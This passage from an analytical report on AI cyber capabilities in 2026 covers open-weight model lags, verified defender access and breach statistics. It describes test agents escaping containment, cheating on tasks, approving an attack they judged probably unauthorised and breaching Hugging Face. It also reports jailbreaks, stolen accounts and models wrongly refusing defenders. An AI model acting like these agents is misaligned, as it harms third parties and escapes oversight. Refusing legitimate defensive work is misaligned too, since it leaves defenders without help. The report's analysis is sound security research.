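| ExploitGym: exploits completed in six hours, out of 869 tasks | 39 | 130 | 247 | 293 |

The column for Mythos 5, Anthropic's restricted model, is based on eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026). Z.ai's own page on its model, *GLM-5.3*, lists the same figures under Fable 5, "w/ fallback", so it is unclear which Anthropic model Z.ai compared with its own, or whether safeguards affected the scores.

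GLM-5.3's lead over Anthropic's model in finding vulnerabilities is too small to mean much, at about ten of CyberGym's 1,507 tasks in a single run. Its deficit in writing exploits is much larger. Z.ai based the six-hour limit on a service that produces 115 tokens a second, so a criminal with slower hardware would complete fewer exploits in that time.

Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks to test the model and strengthen its safeguards. In the meantime, it gave selected security partners access in controlled environments and reserved the most sensitive exploit-writing features for partners it had vetted. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI said that, as far as he knew, no Chinese developer had publicly given safety as a reason for such a delay before. OpenAI and Anthropic have similar restrictions, with no end date, on their models that are strongest at hacking. Z.ai's restrictions could work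 only until it released the weights, and the company acknowledged that it could not control how people changed or used the model afterwards.

GLM-5.3's weights appeared on Hugging Face on 28 August under a permissive licence. It requires a security review only for organisations with annual revenue above $10 billion that want to offer the model to others as a service, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026). Criminals would presumably ignore a stricter licence anyway. Hardware is a bigger obstacle, because the model needs at least 217 gigabytes, which KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) calls brutal. People who can't afford the hardware can rent it.

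### Later tests of GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro

Independent testers agree that GLM-5.3 was a large step forward but disagree on how far it trailed closed models. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, compared it to Mythos Preview, released less than five months earlier, because both could build complete exploits without help. They also found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time but did not work on Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and benefits if people think open-weight models are dangerous. But they also cite a September CAISI assessment that ranked GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models for hacking.

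*Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* (Lee and Barry, 2026) uses an index that combines several tests and finds that GLM-5.3 was level with the closed models of early 2026. That would put it behind Mythos Preview. On ExploitBench alone, the two models are close. Z.ai reported 54 percent for GLM-5.3 and CAISI measured 57 percent for Mythos Preview, although the test conditions were not identical. The index and ExploitBench may give different results because they measure different things. Lee and Barry work for the research organisation Epoch AI, which in May had found a lag of only four months in general ability.

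The most recent result is for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot released in October and published as open weights in November. AISI built three new ranges with stronger security than The Last Ones, including real-time antivirus software, according to Data Governance Signal's *UK AI Security Institute finds open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos*, but still no human defenders. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that Kimi completed the attack on a small company network in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. Kimi also succeeded once on a harder version, which Mythos 5 nearly completed.

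These results show that Kimi, which anyone can download, is at least in the same range as a model that Anthropic keeps under tight control. Ten attempts each are too few to show that Kimi is better or that the two models are equal, because three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate from about 7 to 65 percent. Kimi refused none of the tasks. A successful attack cost about $42, so if failed attempts cost the same, an attacker who succeeded three times in ten would pay about $140 per success.

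Neither model completed the hardest range, but OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both had. Closed models therefore still have a clear lead.

| Open-weight model | Test | Closed models it matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 70 short tasks | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | 70 short tasks | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Almost 7 months |
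| GLM-5.3 | Combined index | Best closed models of early 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | New ranges | Mythos 5 (June 2026) | 4 months, or 5 to the publication of its weights |

The lags don't show a clear trend over these months, and the tests differ too much to detect a small trend. In July AISI warned that it could not predict from its results whether open-weight models would repeat the jumps that closed models made in April. By December at least one open-weight model had matched a closed model newer than the April ones. The NCSC expects open-weight models to reach the level of today's best closed models in 2027.

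### Why publication is permanent and the lag is useful

If a closed model turns out to be more dangerous than tests suggested, its developer can still add safeguards or withdraw it, but nobody can recall published weights. Z.ai's page for GLM-5.3 has recorded more than 410,000 downloads in a month, and other people have posted 37 compressed versions. If Z.ai deleted the page, those copies would remain. By contrast, a developer that waits can still publish later.

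Tests run before an open-weight model is released may also understate what it will eventually be able to do, because users can train it further or build better scaffolding for it for as long as they like. AISI says its results probably underestimate open-weight models slightly, because it made no special effort to improve their performance.

The lag matters because it gives defenders time to prepare. A developer can offer its strongest closed model to trusted defenders first, so they can find and fix flaws before attackers can download a similar model. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. Fasano and colleagues report that the project's participants found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software.

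After defenders find a flaw, it still has to be fixed and the fix installed, so a small change in the lag can make a big difference to how long they have to search. Suppose a software maker needs one month to fix a flaw and its customers need two more to install the fix. If the lag shrinks from seven months to four, a drop of less than half, the time defenders have to look for flaws shrinks by three-quarters, from four months to one. By the same reasoning, when Z.ai held back GLM-5.3 for two weeks, its partners had time to find some flaws, but everyone else had little time to install fixes.

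Fixes can help attackers too, as the exploit_agent case showed. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for Firefox into working exploits before users had received the update. Most companies, including one the size of Calder Fittings, will never be among the trusted defenders. For them, preparing means installing fixes faster and taking ordinary precautions, as the NCSC also recommends.

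### Whether ordinary intrusions need a frontier model

The lag matters less if attackers don't need the best models, and Uren (2026) argues in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that ordinary hacking no longer requires them. He thinks the attacker in OALABS's logs, for example, could now do the same with Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model from Alibaba that runs on a user's own computer. He concludes that governments can't succeed with strict guardrails and export bans on the strongest models, and should put their effort into making computer systems more secure.

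AISI's results support much of this. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.5, the model that OALABS's attacker mostly used. Aur0ra's agent ran on Sonnet 4.5, which is weaker. So by June 2026 attackers could download a model roughly as capable as those behind some of the best-documented intrusions. That month, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from using Mythos. By November, anyone could download a model that did about as well as Mythos 5 on AISI's new ranges.

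The evidence is weaker for Uren's own example. AISI did not test Qwen 3.6 in its July comparison, and the open-weight models that did best, GLM-5.3 (753 billion parameters) and Kimi K3 (2.8 trillion), are far too large for an ordinary desktop computer. In 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for consumer hardware matched the best models from up to a year earlier. Epoch AI measured general ability rather than hacking, but that lag may be a better guide to what a criminal can run at home.

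Uren also accepts that attackers can't just tell an open-weight model to carry out a whole campaign, and says the benefit goes mainly to experts. He wrote this in June, before Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones unaided. The best closed models may still make a large difference to attacks that used to be rare, such as those that depend on new zero-days or get through strong defences. Restricting these models could prevent some of those attacks, even if it did nothing to stop attacks that exploit stolen passwords and unpatched software. The overall benefit would depend on what share of the total harm comes from rare attacks, which model tests can't measure.

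### What defenders and researchers gain

Open-weight models also help defenders and researchers. A bank can use one to look for flaws in its private code without sending the code to another company. The bank can also adapt the model to its own systems, and it pays only for the computing. No developer can later change the model or switch it off. AISI adds that some safety research, including some of its own, requires access to the weights. Open-weight models are also less likely to refuse a defender's request. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach after closed models declined to help.

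Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 as a benefit to defenders, and says its models have found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects. That work is useful, but it doesn't support publishing the weights, because Z.ai could have found the same flaws with a closed model. The stronger arguments for publication are privacy, independence from a supplier and the freedom to study the model.

Whether defenders gain more than attackers is disputed. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, thinks a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, calls this overstated because a ransomware crew can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Delangue's argument works best for software that updates itself, where one fix can protect millions of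 people within days. Hospitals often have to keep old equipment running and test each update before installing it, so they may be exposed to attackers with a new model for months after a fix exists.

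## Hugging Face's blocked investigation and verified access for defenders

In July 2026 an AI system broke into Hugging Face, the platform that hosts GLM-5.3 and thousands of other open-weight models. The company's security team asked leading commercial models to help analyse the attack, but their guardrails blocked the requests, so the team ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers. The attackers turned out to be OpenAI's models, which had escaped from a hacking test. The case is good evidence that guardrails can obstruct defenders in an emergency, but not that they fail against criminals. Anthropic and OpenAI now try to reduce the problem by verifying customers who do security work, which mainly helps defenders who get approved before they need access.

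### How OpenAI's models got into Hugging Face

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) describes an intrusion that began in the system that processes uploaded datasets. The attacker then stole credentials and spent a weekend moving through several groups of internal servers. An autonomous agent system carried out the whole attack in many thousands of actions. It reached some internal datasets, but Hugging Face found no sign that it had altered the public models. The company closed the entry point, rebuilt the affected servers and reported the attack to law enforcement, but did not know who was responsible.

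Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents were its own. It had been testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model on ExploitGym, a set of exploit-writing tasks. To measure the models' maximum capability, OpenAI had reduced their refusals and left out the classifiers it applies to customers' requests. The test environment was supposed to keep the models off the internet.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents in training runs found a way onto the internet in May and began leaving each other messages in an internal software store. In early July their activity knocked the store out of service. OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed testing, but the agents were soon back online and looking for the answers to their tasks. On 10 July they found Hugging Face credentials that users had exposed publicly. By 12 July they had administrator-level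 control of several groups of Hugging Face's servers.

OpenAI thinks the agents persisted partly because some of the tasks may have been impossible. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed with each other during the incident. Most agents already had the right answer by cheating, but they had read that the test would also check how they got it. OpenAI's version didn't check this, so breaking into Hugging Face didn't improve their scores. Some agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorised. One paused over this, and another posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline.

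OpenAI's security team discovered the activity, as the company said in July, but the alert came on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face's public disclosure. One of OpenAI's teams had seen agents reach the internet in late May, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warnings. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

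### Why commercial models refused the evidence

To find out what the intruder had done, Hugging Face's team had to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events. The team first sent the material to commercial models. Hugging Face didn't name them in its disclosure, but *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, a DeepLearning.AI article, identifies them as Claude Opus and Fable.

The log was full of real attack commands and exploit code. A filter that looks for exploit code will find it whether the customer is studying the attack or carrying it out. Hugging Face says the guardrails "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker".

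GLM-5.2, which was roughly as good at hacking as a closed model from February, did the analysis without this problem. The team used it to reconstruct the order of events, list the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys, all within hours instead of the usual days. The model ran on Hugging Face's own servers, so neither the attacker's data nor the stolen credentials had to go to another company.

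Linder and colleagues propose judging the technical substance of a request, which might have helped here because a timeline of a finished attack is of little use to an attacker. But an attacker could paste in a failed exploit and ask for an "analysis" of what went wrong, so a developer would still have to decide which parts of an investigation to allow.

The incident shows that wrongful refusals happen in real emergencies, but not how often they happen or how much harm they do. Hugging Face didn't report how long it spent on the blocked requests. It also had the hardware and staff to switch models, which made the refusals much less of a problem than they would have been for a company like Calder Fittings.

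The breach is even weaker evidence about criminals. Hugging Face complained that the attacker "was bound by no usage policy" while its own investigators were blocked. The description was fair, but the attacker was unrestricted because OpenAI had deliberately relaxed the safeguards. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* confirms that the models lacked the cyber safeguards the company applies to its products. A criminal with an ordinary OpenAI account would have had to get past those safeguards, and the incident does not show whether that would have been difficult. Hugging Face itself wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

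### How often models refuse defenders

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) provides better evidence of how often models refuse defenders' requests. It tested models on 2,390 requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, an American contest in which students defend computer networks. Models refused requests with security-sensitive words 2.72 times as often as neutral requests with the same meaning. They refused 34.3 percent of requests for malware analysis and 43.8 percent of requests about hardening systems, or configuring them to be more difficult to attack.

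A model became more likely to refuse when students told it they had permission to do the work. The researchers suggest that models treat such explanations as a sign of bad intent. That is plausible, because attackers often claim to be authorised testers, and a model trained to resist those claims may learn to distrust anyone who makes them. Yet in Talos's logs, some attackers got help by making the same claims. A customer's stated purpose therefore seems to be an unreliable guide to their intent.

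The refusal rates may not apply outside the contest, since students under time pressure might phrase requests differently from professionals. The models also date from March 2026 or earlier. Defenders still encounter refusals, though. When a writer for the security site AppSec Santa (2026) asked Claude Code to explain malware that targeted Claude Code itself, the agent refused and referred the writer to Anthropic's verification programme.

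The researchers point out that an autonomous defensive agent can't reword a refused request the way a person can, so wrongful refusals may do more harm as companies automate more of their security work.

### Why most blocked requests can be legitimate

A stricter filter stops more attackers, but it also stops more defenders. Defenders presumably send many more requests than attackers, so even if a filter is fairly accurate, most of the requests it blocks could be legitimate.

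Suppose a developer receives 100,000 security-related requests, of which 1,000 are malicious. Its filter blocks 90 percent of the malicious requests and 5 percent of the legitimate ones. The filter therefore blocks 900 malicious requests and 4,950 legitimate ones, so about 85 percent of the blocked requests are legitimate.

The developer then adopts a stricter filter, which blocks 98 percent of malicious requests and 15 percent of legitimate ones. The table also shows what happens if the developer verifies the customers who send 80 percent of the legitimate requests and exempts them from this filter.

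| Filter | Malicious requests blocked | Legitimate requests blocked | Legitimate share of all blocked requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 900 | 4,950 | 85% |
| Stricter | 980 | 14,850 | 94% |
| Stricter, with verified customers exempt | 980 | 2,970 | 75% |

Without verification, the stricter filter blocks 124 more legitimate requests for every additional malicious one. That could be worth it if the malicious request would have led to a ransomware attack on a hospital and the legitimate ones were routine code reviews, but not if one of the legitimate requests came from the hospital's own investigators. With verification, the developer blocks more attackers and fewer defenders than it did originally.

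These numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on misuse being rare. If 20 percent of the requests were malicious, only about 18 percent of those blocked by the original filter would be legitimate. A high share of legitimate requests among those blocked therefore doesn't by itself show that a filter is badly made.

In June 2026 the US government wanted a stricter filter. Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026) reports that the government's ban on foreigners using Mythos also covered Fable 5. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #173* that the administration would let Fable return once Anthropic fixed a particular jailbreak. He thought Anthropic couldn't fix it, because a model needs the same skill to write secure code and to find flaws.

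Mowshowitz is right that a developer can't remove one ability and keep the other, but a filter can allow some steps and block others, as Linder and colleagues propose. However, defenders sometimes need a working exploit too, to check that a flaw is real or that a fix works.

### Checking the customer instead of the request

Verification lets a developer consider who is making a request, which the text alone can't reliably show. The table describes the main schemes, using the current terms in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) and OpenAI's published terms for Daybreak. Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview, began in April.

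| Scheme | Who can qualify | What it unlocks | What stays restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Organisations and individuals who do security work | Incident response, malware analysis and checks on whether flaws are real | Penetration testing and exploit development |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Testing firms and organisations' own testing teams | Authorised penetration testing and exploit development | High-risk tests of critical infrastructure |
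| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations with permission to test critical systems | Tests of systems such as power grids and bank transfers | Activities banned in every tier |
| Anthropic: Project Glasswing | Organisations that Anthropic selected | Mythos Preview for defensive work | Any use outside that purpose |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Organisations, governments and individual adults | Fewer refusals on some models for work such as malware analysis | Normal refusals on the newest models |
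| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Approved organisations | Fewer refusals on more models, and access to specialised security models | The strongest specialised model, without separate approval |

Anthropic doesn't require verification for everyday work such as reviewing code or patching known flaws. When verification is required, individuals must prove their identity with a government photo ID, and organisations with their registration details. Red Team applicants must also show evidence of their work and attest to security measures that include background checks. Up to 75 people in an organisation can use the Red Team tier, and up to 25 can use Specialized Access.

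In every access tier, Anthropic bans extortion, denial-of-service attacks, mass destruction of data and any request with a stated malicious purpose. It also warns that approved customers will still have some legitimate requests blocked. By default, these customers must let Anthropic keep their data so that it can continue to look for misuse after verifying them.

OpenAI's scheme depends more on which model the customer uses. Daybreak Blue reduces refusals on older models such as GPT-5.6 Sol, but GPT-6.2 Astra keeps its standard safeguards unless the customer has Daybreak Red. Individuals can't apply for Red, although OpenAI has made a few exceptions. An independent researcher therefore generally can't get fewer refusals on OpenAI's newest models, but could use Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 through Defense Access. Both companies let customers test only systems they own or have permission to test.

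### Releasing the strongest models to defenders first

Project Glasswing was much more exclusive at first. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists 11 launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and says Anthropic gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. In June it invited about 150 more organisations, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*.

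For these partners, Anthropic relied mainly on its choice of customers to prevent misuse. *Project Glasswing*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's documentation for the model, explains that classifiers monitored the partners' requests for misuse but did not block them. This approach avoids wrongful blocks, but it can work only while there are few enough customers to vet carefully.

VPNCentral's *Anthropic Expands Project Glasswing as Claude Mythos Preview Reaches 150 More Organizations* reports that Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview restricted because no company had yet worked out how to build robust safeguards against misuse. The programmer Simon Willison agreed with the restriction in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing* (2026). He noted that the model had found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and thought the software industry needed time to prepare.

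Anthropic has since found a way to sell similar models more widely. mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos* explains that Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, which declines high-risk security requests or passes them to one of Anthropic's Opus models. Mythos has looser safeguards and is for customers Anthropic has vetted.

OpenAI did something similar in September with GPT-6 Astra, the first model it rated "Critical" for hacking ability. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that only a small group of testers would get the model's most advanced security features. The version for everyone else could review code and patch flaws but would not write even a demonstration exploit, according to the blog post *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026). The staggered release annoyed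 many users. TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised and promised broader access soon.

### Anthropic's pause on general releases

In November 2026 Anthropic went further and stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public until it could improve its misuse classifiers. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as writing that the classifiers "were not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". The pause has already delayed some launches.

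CyberScoop's article conflates the pause on releases with a training delay that Amodei announced on the same day. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) distinguishes the two. Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment. The pause on releases has no fixed length because it depends on the classifiers.

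Amodei argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that whether people can misuse an AI system for a cyberattack depends on the developer's safeguards and how the developer tests them. If a filter isn't accurate enough, a developer can set it loosely and help more attackers, or set it strictly and block more defenders. Anthropic avoids both by delaying general release, but most defenders then have to wait too. The passage CyberScoop quotes covers only general release, so Anthropic could still offer new models to verified customers. Amodei also doesn't specify there whether the classifiers that fell short were for hacking or another danger, such as biological weapons.

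A pause by one company gains less time if others keep releasing similar models. Anyone can already download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which did about as well as Mythos 5 in AISI's tests. The pause therefore mainly delays access to abilities that open-weight models don't have yet.

### Small organisations

Critics of verified access worry that it favours large companies. Most of Glasswing's launch partners were technology giants, and the requirements for the stronger tiers suit organisations that already have a security department. Calder Fittings doesn't have a testing team, so it couldn't qualify for Red Team Access. It would have to hire a testing firm, which would need Anthropic's approval to use Claude on a client's systems.

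Anthropic has answered part of this criticism. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation can qualify if it has been registered for at least a year, publishes information about its services, employs two certified testers and can document recent work. Individuals can get Defense Access with an ordinary paid subscription. OpenAI says it wants very few users to need trusted access. That would be the best solution if its filters become accurate enough.

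Getting approval in time is a harder problem. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days and on Red Team Access within two weeks, though Red Team decisions currently take longer because of high demand. Those times are reasonable for planned work, but OpenAI's agents went from running their first code on Hugging Face's servers to controlling several groups of those servers in about a day. Calder's IT staff might not learn that they need approval until a model refuses to read their logs on a Saturday morning.

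Hugging Face joined OpenAI's programme only after the breach. It advises other companies to choose a capable model that they can run themselves, and to vet it before an attack. This would avoid refusals, but it is easier for a company whose business is hosting AI models than for, say, a manufacturer. Smaller companies could have a security firm do this for them, or apply for verified access before an attack.

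### Stolen and borrowed access

An account with fewer restrictions is worth more to a thief, and criminals already advertise accounts that they say are meant for vetted defenders. *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* describes how members of a Discord group got into Mythos Preview without Anthropic's approval, partly through a contractor's access, and concludes that restricting a model mostly keeps out people who ask for permission.

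The companies mainly respond by making verified accounts harder to steal and stolen ones less useful. According to OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber common issues and troubleshooting*, individuals need a hardware security key, a small device they must have with them to log in. Anthropic makes verified customers replace their access keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December 2026 it will stop accepting long-lived keys even in the lowest tier. Under the seven-day rule, the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates who used one company's stolen key for about three weeks would have had to steal a new key at least twice.

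These measures work less well against an employee who abuses approved access or an intruder who controls an approved user's computer. Anthropic relies on monitoring to catch such cases. It also relies partly on customers' own statements that they have the required security measures.

Verification can still be worthwhile even if some accounts are stolen. In the invented example, suppose attackers sent 50 of their 1,000 requests through stolen verified accounts, where the filter blocked nothing. The stricter filter would still stop 931 of the 1,000, compared with 900 under the original filter. Verification would stop fewer malicious requests than the original filter only if attackers sent more than about 80 of them through verified accounts. But those requests might also be the most dangerous, because someone who steals a verified account probably wants help that other accounts can't get.

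### Who counts as a defender

Private companies decide who gets verified access, and they can take it away. Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. An organisation that Anthropic turns down can apply again after seven days, but the application goes back to Anthropic. OpenAI considers, among other things, how much an applicant could strengthen security more widely, which leaves it a lot of room for judgement.

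Some of these judgements are political. In an October version of its programme page, Anthropic said it considers the laws an organisation operates under and whether anyone could force the organisation to hand over access. It also takes more care with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. These concerns are sensible because the same skills are useful for espionage and defence, but a company in a country that Anthropic distrusts may be defending an ordinary hospital.

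Delangue made a more general objection in OpenAI's announcement of the breach, where he said that no single company working in secret would solve AI safety and called for "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere". Open-weight models come closest to providing this access, but they also provide it to attackers.

Anthropic replies that it wants to get these abilities to defenders as widely as it responsibly can, and that organisations it turns down can keep using its generally available models. Those models are enough for a company that mostly wants its code reviewed, but they are less useful to one that needs to analyse malware because, as Anthropic acknowledges, its classifiers may interrupt such work if the organisation isn't verified.

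Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access, the tier for the most sensitive work, in collaboration with the US government. This gives the decisions some public authority but may do little to reassure defenders in other countries. For now, a European power company that wants to use this tier to test its own grid needs approval from Anthropic, which consults the US government. Anthropic says it is working with the government to make more organisations eligible, in the US and abroad.

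## Whether attacks have become more frequent or more damaging

Safeguards that sometimes obstruct defenders are easier to justify if attackers do much more harm with AI than they did before. By early December 2026 there was little public evidence that they did. Attackers had exploited some newly published flaws within a day or two, and breaches cost victims more on average, but nobody had shown that AI had increased the number of victims. In October defenders disclosed many serious flaws, at least one of them found with AI. Attackers used the best-known ones in at least one real campaign, but the mass break-ins that many people feared had not happened by the end of October.

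### What more harm would look like

Criminals can use AI more without the number of victims rising. The gang that robbed Calder Fittings, for example, could use a coding agent to finish work two hours earlier each day while attacking as many companies as before. Attackers can also use AI on attempts that fail, or to rob victims whom another gang would have robbed anyway. Defenders use AI too, so attacks can get better without succeeding more often.

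Better evidence of harm would be more victims, less time between a flaw's publication and the first attack, larger losses, or successful break-ins by people who previously lacked the skill. Each needs to be compared with the earlier trend. If break-ins grew by 10 percent a year both before and after attackers had useful AI, AI probably made little difference to the total. If growth jumped to 30 percent, AI would be one possible explanation, along with wars, new criminal groups and better reporting.

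### Verizon's breach data

Verizon's 2026 Data Breach Investigations Report covers more than 31,000 security incidents and 22,000 confirmed breaches in 145 countries (Security Point Break, *The 5 Biggest Shifts in Verizon’s 2026 DBIR*, 2026). In 31 percent of the breaches, attackers got in by exploiting a vulnerability. According to Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), this was the first time vulnerability exploitation had overtaken stolen credentials. Stolen credentials accounted for 13 percent (Underhill, *2026 Verizon DBIR*, 2026).

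The 31 percent covers every breach that began with an exploited flaw, whether or not anyone used AI. Some people mistook it for the share of breaches that involved AI, as in the headlines of ThaiCERT's *Verizon DBIR Report Reveals AI Assisted Exploitation and Cyberattacks* (2026) and Devdiscourse's *AI-related data breaches surpass stolen credentials in cyber incidents, Verizon report says*. Verizon's announcement may have encouraged the confusion by describing these breaches as happening "in an AI world".

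At least some of Verizon's information about AI comes from the banned Claude accounts that Guru and colleagues studied. TeckNexus' *Verizon's 2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* gives one of Verizon's AI figures, an average of 15 attack techniques per threat actor. No one can tell from the account records which of the 22,000 breaches, if any, the account holders caused.

A larger share doesn't necessarily mean more attacks, either. A sample might include 250 break-ins through software flaws and 750 by other means. If better login security prevents 200 of the others the following year, the share through flaws rises from 25 to 31 percent, even though there are still only 250 of them.

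Verizon judged AI's main effect to be "operational", meaning that AI automates and scales up techniques that defenders already know how to detect. But its data is from 2025, before the latest frontier models, so it doesn't cover what attackers have done with those models.

### Speed and losses

Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026), which covers a later period, similarly found that AI was mostly speeding up familiar attacks. The company investigates thousands of incidents a year and collects data from more than 625,000 customers, but it relies on individual cases for this finding because AI assistance often leaves no trace that a victim's security software can record.

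In the main case, Sophos knew that an attacker had used about a dozen agents to develop malware because the attacker's files were on a device it could examine. Its analysts think the agents did weeks of work in days, but faster preparation doesn't show that the intrusions themselves were faster or more frequent. Sophos thinks AI-assisted attacks are probably more common than any security company can prove. That is likely, but if companies can't count these attacks, they also can't tell how quickly they are increasing.

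Sophos reports that attackers exploited a flaw in Ivanti Sentry, a product that controls mobile devices' access to company systems, within 24 hours of someone publishing demonstration code, and one in LiteLLM within 36 hours of its disclosure. These two cases don't show how quickly attackers exploit flaws on average, and neither shows by itself that the attackers used AI. But in June 2026 the American cybersecurity agency CISA responded to the general problem of fast exploitation by cutting its deadline for fixing the highest-risk flaws to three days, and cited AI as a reason.

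Sophos cites Mandiant figures showing that email phishing fell to 6 percent of initial infections, even though AI can write fluent phishing emails, while voice phishing rose to 11 percent. AI may have contributed to the voice phishing, since Sophos found criminals advertising voice bots, but the figures don't separate calls made by bots from calls made by people.

The evidence on losses is mixed. IBM's annual study of breach costs covered 602 organisations breached between March 2025 and February 2026. ASIS International's *Average Cost Of A Data Breach Hits Six Million Dollars* reports that the average cost rose 18 percent in Germany and 22 percent in South Africa. The study excluded breaches of more than 115,380 records, and an average cost per breach doesn't measure how many breaches there were. TeckNexus reports that ransom payments were declining. Breach costs can rise while ransom payments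 fall, because a company has to rebuild its systems and inform its customers even if it pays no ransom.

Incident records are least useful for judging attackers' skill. Calder's managers would know that somebody had stolen their customer records, but not whether the thief was highly experienced or relied on a good coding agent.

### The British figures

The NCSC counted 204 "nationally significant" incidents in the year to August 2025, up from 89 the year before, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK* (2025). At the CYBERUK conference in 2026, the agency's chief executive, Richard Horne, said the rate was four a week and had been fairly steady since the previous October, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026). Since 204 a year is also about four a week, the rate more than doubled and then levelled off.

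Coding agents do not seem to be the main cause of the doubling, because most of the known intrusions with agents came after it. Horne also said that hostile governments were now behind most of the incidents, and international tension may lead governments to attack more, whatever tools they have. In a later lecture he said that the NCSC had managed more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and its supporting organisations in the year to May 2026. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports that he linked about three-quarters of those to states.

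But the count of nationally significant incidents would leave out many of the attacks that AI is most likely to make cheaper. If agents let small gangs rob ten times as many companies like Calder Fittings, hardly any of those robberies would be counted.

In November the NCSC became more worried about the future. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports Horne's warning of a "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents. Officials based the warning on the growing number of flaws that software makers were finding, including more than a thousand that the Linux kernel project fixed in one month. Experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. The NCSC also thinks it "highly likely" that criminals will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on British critical infrastructure by 2028.

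### Black October

Some people called October 2026 "Black October" because so many serious flaws became public within a few weeks. *Is this the new cyber normal?* (Silcock, 2026) lists problems in GitLab, the hosting company Railway and LiteLLM, among others. The most alarming were two flaws in the programming language PHP, together known as PHP2Shell, that could let an outsider run commands on a web server. By some estimates, more than 70 percent of websites use PHP.

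Defenders found the two PHP flaws with help from AI. An outside audit had pointed out one of them in 2024, but PHP's developers knew of no way to use it to run code and couldn't agree on a fix. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reports that a researcher at the security company Calif reported both flaws on 11 August 2026, and that OpenAI and two security companies also found them. According to EconoTimes' *AI-Assisted Research Identified One of Two Critical PHP Flaws* (2026), OpenAI said that Calif had used GPT-5.6 Sol to identify one of them.

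The PHP Foundation released fixes on 21 October, a day earlier than planned, because details had leaked. Calif had published a demonstration video by mistake, and one software distributor had released the fix early, which gave attackers a chance to study it. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempts to exploit the flaw to 17 October. Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline, which was harmful even where nobody had broken in.

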